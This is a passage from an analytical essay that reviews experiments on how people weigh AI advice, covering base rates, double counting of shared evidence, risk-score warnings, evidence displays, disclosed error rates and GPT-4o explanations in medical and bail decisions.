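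The loss in this example is less than one percentage point, so the effect is surprising but small. But accuracy measures only whether the final yes or no is right, so it misses part of the damage. If the AI has exactly the same cues as the person, double counting never changes the decision, but it raises a justified 90% confidence to 98.8%. This difference matters to a doctor choosing between a risky operation and another test.

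Low trust offers some protection because, in this model, advice can reduce accuracy only if the overlap exceeds 1 minus half the trust. That threshold is 50% for a person with full trust and 87.5% for a person with a trust of 0.25. Kong and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that full trust is always best.

Underuse and double counting have opposite effects, as the example of the doctor at 50% shows. The AI's evidence amounts to 9.5 decibans, but a doctor who gives it the radiologists' weight of 0.26 adds only 2.5 decibans and ends up at 64%.

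| Where the AI's evidence comes from | Full weight | Weight of 0.26 | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scan the doctor has not seen | 90% | 64% | 90% |
| The scan the doctor has already read | 90% | 64% | 50% |

Underuse adds 26 points of error when the evidence is new, but removes most of the error when it isn't. Training doctors to trust the AI more would reduce the error in the first case but increase it in the second. The right level of trust differs between the two cases, so the doctor needs to know whether the evidence is new.

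A more capable AI does not necessarily overlap less with what a person already knows. Amin and colleagues show that if it simply draws more cues from the same pool, the share that the person already has stays about the same. In both papers, once an AI is capable enough, it does better alone than with a person who keeps neglecting the overlap. The assumption that the pool stays the same is debatable, because a new kind of scan or access to patients' notes would change what an AI can draw on.

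Neither model includes a person who counts the base rate twice. In Amin and colleagues' model, the person understands the prior correctly. Kong and colleagues mostly assume even odds, where counting the base rate twice has no effect, and their extension to other base rates adds the prior only once.

### How much weight workers gave to chatbots

Kong and colleagues estimated trust using data from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Workers first answered alone and rated their confidence, then answered again with either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers.

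Workers' accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% with AI help. But their estimated trust was only 0.285, meaning they gave the AI's information a little over a quarter of its rational weight. GPT-4o alone was right 88.4% of the time, while workers who used it were right 85.1% of the time. Workers who used Llama did about as well as Llama alone.

The researchers also simulated a rule for settling disagreements between a worker and the AI. The rule chose the answer more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the AI's record on that question. It followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for workers, and raised accuracy by 2.6 points. With Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. Unlike the rule, the workers could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning.

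The figure of a quarter probably overstates how irrational the workers were. The researchers measured the strength of the AI's information by how often the model answered each question correctly over as many as 50 attempts. In 62% of the observations it was always right or always wrong, which they treated as 99.5% certainty in one direction or the other, or about 23 decibans. A worker who saw one conversation could not have known how reliable the AI was on that question, which may explain some of the apparent distrust.

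ChatBench also provides little evidence of double counting. The estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. It was about 20% in mathematics and close to zero in moral reasoning. The data rule out the possibility that workers ignore the overlap completely, but the overlap is too small to show how well they allow for it. The radiologists are a better test because they read the same image as their AI.

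### An AI with the wrong base rates

So far the AI's base rate has matched the doctor's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the AI's base rate is badly wrong. Its 46 participants, who were in the UK and mostly had no medical expertise, decided whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue, based on ten symptoms that don't clearly point to any one of them. The instructions described colds as the most common human disease and dengue as very rare in Europe.

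Participants used two AI tools for 60 cases each. The researchers had trained one tool on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other on data in which about 90% of cases were dengue. Participants did not know how the training data differed. For each case, they gave an answer, saw the tool's advice and could then revise their answer. The researchers picked cases so that each tool's advice was right exactly half the time.

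| Situation | Appropriate response | Balanced tool | Unbalanced tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant wrong, AI right | Switch to the AI's answer | 55% | 12% |
| Participant right, AI wrong | Keep the first answer | 58% | 75% |

With the unbalanced tool, participants resisted bad advice more often but also rejected most of the good advice. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that people noticed the tool's bias and stopped relying on it. Participants may instead have been using the base rate, since anyone who believes that dengue is very rare has good reason to reject a tool that keeps suggesting it.

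The unbalanced tool still influenced participants. Its advice raised the odds that they would choose dengue over a cold by more than half, while the balanced tool's advice lowered those odds by about a fifth. Over the trials with the unbalanced tool, participants also became more likely to choose dengue in their first answers, before they saw any advice on the case. They may have picked up the tool's learned prior. If doctors do the same, asking for their opinion before showing them the AI's would not make the two opinions fully independent.

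Von Felten and colleagues interpret this as an AI bias amplifying base-rate neglect, but the evidence for that is weak. Participants initially chose dengue less often than a cold, so they showed little neglect of its rarity for the AI to amplify. The analysis of this interaction was exploratory, and the researchers accept that anchoring on the advice could explain part of the pattern. The sample was also small, the patients were artificial, and the AI was wrong half the time, an error rate at which few people would keep using a medical tool.

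Another problem is that the cases did not match the base rates in the instructions, because the researchers drew them from data with equal numbers of colds, influenza and dengue. A participant who took into account that dengue is rare would have given many answers that the researchers counted as wrong, so the scores for appropriate reliance partly penalize people for using the base rate they had read.

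## Experiments that disclose the basis of AI advice

Von Felten and colleagues did not tell participants that one of the two tools had learned from data in which about 90% of cases were dengue. Someone who knew this could have discounted the tool's suggestions of dengue and still taken its suggestions of a cold seriously. In other experiments, researchers disclosed part of the basis of AI advice, such as its error rates or the evidence behind it, and measured how people used the information.

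A disclosure can affect beliefs, decisions and appropriate reliance differently. Suppose a doctor operates whenever they estimate the chance of disease to be above 60%. A disclosure that lowers the estimate from 90% to 70% changes the doctor's belief but not the decision. If it lowers the estimate to 50%, the doctor doesn't operate, which is an improvement only if the AI was wrong about this patient. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so a disclosure that makes people reject good and bad advice equally often has not helped them tell the two apart.

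People's yes-or-no answers can also conflict with their probability estimates. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021), people predicted that defendants would be arrested again even when they put the chance well below 50%.

### Warnings about a risk score

After the Loomis ruling, judges in Wisconsin could see COMPAS scores only with a written warning about the tool's limits. *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested whether such warnings work. In the study, 878 lay people in the United States who had served on juries or had similar experience estimated the risk of reoffending and decided whether to grant bail in fifty past cases. The researchers knew whether the defendant in each case had reoffended.

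Max Planck Law's *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* reports that the warnings changed participants' estimates and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. Participants also became no better at identifying the defendants who reoffended within two years.

| Variation | Result |
|---|---|
| Warnings in plain language | Essentially the same |
| Added information about the low accuracy of the predictions | Essentially the same |
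| No initial decision before seeing the prediction | Bail decisions still unaffected |
| More cases of violent crime | Essentially the same |
| Feedback on outcomes, and payment for correct answers | Small, weakly significant effect |
| Feedback, payment and strong graphical warnings | Participants followed the advice less, but did so when it was closer to the truth |

Only the last variation had a clear effect on whether people followed the advice, and it made their reliance less appropriate. Part of the difficulty is that the warning is identical for every defendant, so it doesn't indicate which scores are wrong. It could still help people who give every score too much weight, by making them discount all of them. But these participants may have had little excess trust in the scores. *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, an earlier experiment on bail by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and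 Gummadi, found that machine advice had only a small effect and that feedback did not make people rely on it more.

The warning also doesn't separate the base rate from the case-specific evidence. A judge can learn from it that the reference class is a national sample and that the score might need correcting. But it doesn't give the rate of reoffending in that sample or in Wisconsin, so the judge can't tell whether to adjust the score up or down. Suppose a score stands for a 60% risk in a population where 40% of people reoffend. The same evidence would imply a risk of 49% where 30% reoffend, and 69% where 50% do. A judge who knew both rates could correct the score.

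Real judges may react differently from these participants, who had no responsibility for what a released defendant did next. Albright (2024) studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 50% in marginal cases. Albright distinguishes the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the prediction itself, and suggests that a recommendation protects a judge's reputation if a released defendant commits a violent crime. A judge who wants that protection has a reason to follow a lenient recommendation even without believing the prediction, so a disclosure about the prediction could change the judge's belief without changing the decision.

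### Evidence for every answer in place of a recommendation

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, went further and disclosed the weight of evidence for each feature of a case. They recruited 302 people in the United States, Britain and Australia to judge whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. Participants saw six facts about each house, such as its age, location and construction quality, and divided 100 points among the three price ranges to show how likely they thought each was.

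Each person saw one of three displays, assigned at random. The first showed the AI's prediction and the weights of evidence for it. The second showed the same weights but hid the prediction. The third hid the prediction and showed the weights of evidence for and against all three price ranges. By design, the AI was right about six of the houses and wrong about six.

| Display | Brier score | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Disagreed with the AI when it was right | Appropriate reliance |
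|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 0.290 | 73.9% | 17.8% | 54% |
| Evidence for the hidden prediction | 0.295 | 54.2% | 41.3% | 52% |
| Evidence for all three price ranges | 0.267 | 53.3% | 24.4% | 61% |

The last column is the share of all 12 houses on which people agreed with a correct prediction or disagreed with a wrong one. Someone who always followed the AI would score 50%, as would someone who guessed at random. The display of evidence for all three ranges produced a real but modest improvement over 50%, and it took no longer to use. The other two displays produced very little improvement.

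One of the three displays had a significantly better Brier score than the others, but its score was still poor. A person who gave every chosen answer a 50% chance of being right would have scored 0.25, which is better than all three averages. The scores were poor partly because the AI was wrong about half of the houses, far more often than a useful AI would be.

Hiding the prediction reduced agreement with wrong predictions by about 20 points, but it also made people miss many more correct ones. Adding evidence for the other price ranges eliminated most of these extra misses without increasing agreement with wrong predictions. Le and colleagues think that people who saw evidence for a hidden prediction often ignored the evidence because they couldn't tell which price range it referred to.

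The experiment shows what happens when an AI presents the evidence for every answer and leaves the conclusion to the user. It can't show what disclosing the evidence adds to a prediction, because everyone who saw a prediction also saw the evidence for it.

Replacing the recommendation with evidence for all three ranges is worthwhile only if the AI is wrong fairly often. The change reduced agreement with wrong predictions by 20.6 percentage points, but it also increased disagreement with correct ones by 6.6 points. If those rates stayed the same, the two effects would cancel out for an AI that was right 76% of the time, and showing the recommendation would be better for a more accurate AI. People would probably behave differently with an AI that was rarely wrong, so 76% is only a rough guide. The break-even point may be lower when measured by correct answers, because someone who rejects a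 wrong prediction can still choose the wrong one of the two remaining ranges.

### The base rate missing from the display

This display comes closest to showing the case-specific evidence on its own, but it leaves out the base rate. The omission did no harm in the experiment because the researchers had removed houses from their data until each of the three price ranges had 640, which made their priors equal. The price range with the most evidence in its favour was therefore also the most probable. Le and colleagues note that this holds only when the priors are equal.

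Priors are rarely equal in medicine. Suppose each patient with a cough at a clinic has one of three illnesses, and one patient has a finding that is more common in some of these illnesses than in others.

| Illness | Base rate | Share of patients with the finding | Weight of evidence (decibans) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 80% | 20% | −1.0 | 76% |
| Flu | 10% | 40% | +3.3 | 19% |
| Pneumonia | 10% | 10% | −3.5 | 5% |

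A display of the weights alone would show evidence for flu and against the other two illnesses, even though a cold is four times as probable as flu. A doctor who knew the base rates could combine them with the weights without counting the base rates twice. But Kahneman and Tversky's participants underused base rates even when they had them, so relying on doctors to supply them from memory seems risky.

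Even with the base rates left out, the case-specific evidence can still depend on them. The weight of evidence for flu compares patients who have flu with patients who don't, and most of those without flu have colds. If the developer had trained the model on equal numbers of patients with each illness, the weight for flu would be +4.3 decibans instead of +3.3, even though the finding would be just as common in each illness. This happens only when there are three or more possible answers, and in those cases the display should state the population.

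Le and colleagues' model also treats features as independent within each price range, so it is subject to correlation neglect if, say, well-built houses tend to have good kitchens.

In a smaller experiment, 95 other people judged the same houses and explained their answers in writing. Those who saw evidence for all three price ranges used it more often than those with the other displays, who relied more on their own knowledge of houses. The first group also noticed when two ranges had similar support. One participant described the evidence for low and medium as about equal, and chose medium because its weights varied less.

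Relying more on the evidence did not always help. For one house, every feature favoured a medium price, and there was strong evidence against a high one. Everyone who saw this display chose medium, but the house had sold for a high price. The display may have described the model's reasoning correctly, but the model was wrong and the users had no way to tell.

A user can sometimes correct a model by using knowledge the model lacks. Le and colleagues give the example of a doctor who sees that an AI has given a lot of weight to dense hair in a photograph of a patient's skin. The doctor can ignore that weight and keep the rest, which would be impossible if the AI gave only a single probability. This is a good argument for showing separate weights, but an experiment on house prices with lay people doesn't show how well doctors would make such corrections.

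### Accuracy and error rates

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) tested whether knowing an AI's error rates changes how people use its advice. The 377 participants, all US residents, each saw up to 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that the person pictured was over 21. For each photograph, they then saw an AI's prediction that the person was "more likely" to be over 21 or under 21, and could revise their estimate. This produced 60,252 pairs of estimates.

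The researchers told 189 participants nothing about the AI. They told the other 188 that it was right about 76% of the time, did better than most people, and used only the photograph. With each recommendation, these participants also saw that the AI correctly identified 83% of people over 21 and 70% of people under 21.

The AI recommends "over 21" for 83% of people over 21 and 30% of people under 21, so that recommendation multiplies the odds of being over 21 by 2.8, or adds 4.4 decibans. An "under 21" recommendation divides the odds by 4.1, or subtracts 6.1 decibans. Participants could have applied these likelihood ratios to their own estimates, but as Kovach and colleagues point out, this would be correct only if the AI's errors were unrelated to what the participant had seen in the same photograph.

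The information barely changed how people updated. In both groups, the recommendation had almost no effect on people who already agreed with it and the largest effect on people who had been nearly certain of the opposite. The table compares the average changes for both groups combined with the changes the likelihood ratios would justify if the AI's evidence were independent of the participant's.

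| First estimate that the person is over 21 | AI's recommendation | Actual change (points) | Justified change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less (average 2.5%) | Over 21 | +29 | At most +4 |
| 40% to 50% | Over 21 | +8 | About +24 |
| 50% to 60% | Under 21 | −8 | About −32 |
| 90% or more (average 97.6%) | Under 21 | −20 | At most −7 |

People changed their estimates too little when they were unsure and too much when they were nearly certain. The large changes may be more sensible than they look, because participants typically took about four seconds to make a first estimate, and someone who learns that an AI disagrees with a hasty 2% has reason to suspect that it was too extreme. Still, information about the AI's error rates should have brought both kinds of change closer to the justified ones, and it didn't meaningfully do so.

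Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups either. If we count any estimate above 50% as a prediction that the person is over 21, participants were right 61.8% of the time before the advice and 66.2% afterwards. The AI alone was right 76.3% of the time. The experiment asked only for probabilities, so these predictions are a proxy for actual decisions.

The informed participants seem to have learned something about the AI from what they read, but did not use it to revise their estimates. In a survey afterwards, they misjudged the AI's overall accuracy by 14 points on average, compared with 18 for the other participants. They also thought an "over 21" recommendation was right 71% of the time, compared with 65% for the others.

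One reason may be that people weren't thinking in likelihood ratios. Kovach and colleagues compared several formulas for predicting the revised estimates, and a version of Bayes' rule that allowed for distorted weights did worse than a simpler rule. Under the simpler rule, people keep an estimate that already agrees with the recommendation and move one that disagrees part of the way towards 50%. Someone who follows this rule treats "more likely over 21" as "at least 50%" and has no obvious use for the 83% and 70% figures. The researchers caution that a formula can fit the data without describing how people think.

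The disclosed figures were also easy to misread. The AI's "over 21" recommendations were right 73% of the time and its "under 21" recommendations 80% of the time, but a reader might assume from the figures that these rates were 83% and 70%. To calculate the real rates from the disclosed ones, participants needed to know that half of the people in the photographs were over 21, which the researchers had not told either group. The informed participants wrongly rated "over 21" recommendations as more reliable than "under 21" recommendations, but the uninformed participants did too, so the disclosed figures can't fully explain the error.

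A likelihood ratio is therefore enough for someone revising their own estimate, but not for someone who wants to know how often the advice is right. A display that reported a base rate along with these error rates would serve both.

### Explanations in words

Many AI systems explain the basis of their advice in sentences rather than numbers. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of such explanations on 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. For each of 15 cases, students divided 100 percentage points among five possible medications, then received advice from GPT-4o and could revise their answer. GPT-4o was right 73.4% of the time, while the students had averaged 61.7% on similar questions.

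The researchers gave half of the students advice with an explanation and the other half advice without one. Within each half, some students saw a single recommendation and others saw GPT-4o's top two choices with a probability for each.

In one case, GPT-4o considered a 68-year-old man who had once had a heart attack. It gave one drug a 70% probability and another 30%, and its explanation compared his cholesterol and other blood fats with recommended limits. The explanation showed which facts supported each drug, but not how strongly they did so or how often each drug is the right choice for such patients. Explanations like this come less close to separating base rates from case-specific evidence than Le and colleagues' weights do. The tests of how models explain their own reasoning also give reason to doubt that the stated facts always produced the answer.

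Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when GPT-4o was right and lowered accuracy by 4.9 points when it was wrong. GPT-4o was right often enough that accuracy rose by 3.3 points overall. This gain came from students following the AI more, not from explanations helping them recognize its mistakes.

Showing probabilities didn't protect students from bad advice. When GPT-4o was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 6.6 points among students who saw its top two choices with probabilities, and by 3.1 points among those who saw a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a 70% probability leaves a student in doubt, and a fluent explanation then removes that doubt. Explanations also made students more certain when GPT-4o was wrong.

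Khanna and colleagues used each revision to estimate how accurate the student seemed to think the AI was. Students given explanations treated it as 88.2% accurate when it was right, about 15 points above its true accuracy, and as 79.2% accurate when it was wrong, about 6 points above. The average over all cases was about 86%, roughly 12 points too high.

Some of the 15-point excess in trust may have been justified, because a student who can recognize good advice should trust it more than the AI's overall record warrants. Trust in wrong advice is harder to defend. The explanations raised this measure of trust by only 4.3 points, so most of the excess was probably there without them.

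The effects depended on what students already knew. Explanations helped weaker, overconfident students most. Among stronger students who were suitably unsure, explanations raised accuracy by 3.6 points when GPT-4o was right and lowered it by 12.4 points when it was wrong. Given how often GPT-4o was right, this amounts to a small overall loss. Explanations misled these students most, which matters because a hospital would presumably want its most careful doctors to catch the AI's errors.

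Khanna and colleagues expect the problem to grow as models write more persuasive explanations. That could happen, but their figures also allow for a better outcome. If explanations kept the same effects on right and wrong advice, they would help on average with any AI that was right more than 44% of the time, and the benefit would grow with the AI's accuracy. The experiment used GPT-4o, which is far behind current models, so it can't show whether gains in persuasiveness or accuracy would matter more. Either way, explanations could do just as much harm in the cases where the AI is still wrong.

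If an AI gave explanations only when it was unusually confident, it would achieve an estimated 70% of the best possible benefit, compared with 52% for explaining everything. The idea is promising, but these figures were calculated from the study's existing data, and the policy was not tested on new participants. It would also depend on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy, which is not always the case.

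### How people read reports of evidence

Courts have much longer experience with experts who report the strength of evidence and leave the conclusion to a judge or jury. A forensic scientist may testify about how strongly a fibre or DNA sample supports the prosecution's case, giving a likelihood ratio in words or numbers. The judge or jury must then combine it with everything else in the case.

*Judicial Decision-Making* (Engel, 2022), a survey of experiments, reports several errors in weighing evidence and estimating probabilities. In one experiment, by Martire, Kemp and colleagues, people who heard that an expert had found weak evidence for a claim treated it as evidence against the claim. In others, the way experts presented DNA evidence greatly changed how much weight it received, and statements in words carried more weight than statements in numbers. Judges also tended to overestimate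 the probability of an event when its base rate was very low.

The mistake about weak evidence could affect any display that divides a recommendation into parts. Suppose the base rate is 10% and an AI reports a finding that doubles the odds (about 3 decibans). The correct estimate is 18%, but a doctor who takes "weak evidence for the disease" as a sign that the AI found nothing better might estimate less than 10%. Users will see more small weights as displays divide recommendations into more parts. Le and colleagues' display used six features per house, and a hospital model might use hundreds.

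Engel also cites an experiment in which stating the limits of an expert's evidence had no measurable effect. This fits the COMPAS results, where a general warning about limits changed some beliefs but not decisions. These parallels are limited because an expert witness, unlike a printed weight, can be questioned.

### Testing both halves together

None of these experiments gave people both a base rate and the strength of the evidence in the case. The warnings named a population but gave no frequency, the house-price display showed evidence but no priors, and the face experiment disclosed error rates but not how many people were over 21. The experiments are therefore better evidence about partial disclosure than about presenting base rates and case evidence separately.

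A test of the full split could use cases like Patient A's, where the AI reports 69%. Some doctors would see only that figure, and others would also see the 20% base rate, the population it came from, and the likelihood ratio of 9. The researchers could then tell the doctors that the patient came from a population where the rate is 5%, and check whether those who had seen the base rate and likelihood ratio lowered their estimates to 32%. In other cases, the doctors could learn that the test result belonged to someone else, so the correct estimate would be the base rate. Cases with no errors would show whether the extra information made doctors reject good advice.

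The face experiment suggests that some doctors would have the right figures and still not use them. Another group could enter the local base rate and have the software recalculate the probability, as the tool for predicting antibiotic resistance allows. If this group did much better than the doctors who had to calculate it themselves, the obstacle would be arithmetic, which software can remove. If it did no better, the doctors would more likely have failed to notice that the base rate was wrong, which a better calculator would not fix.
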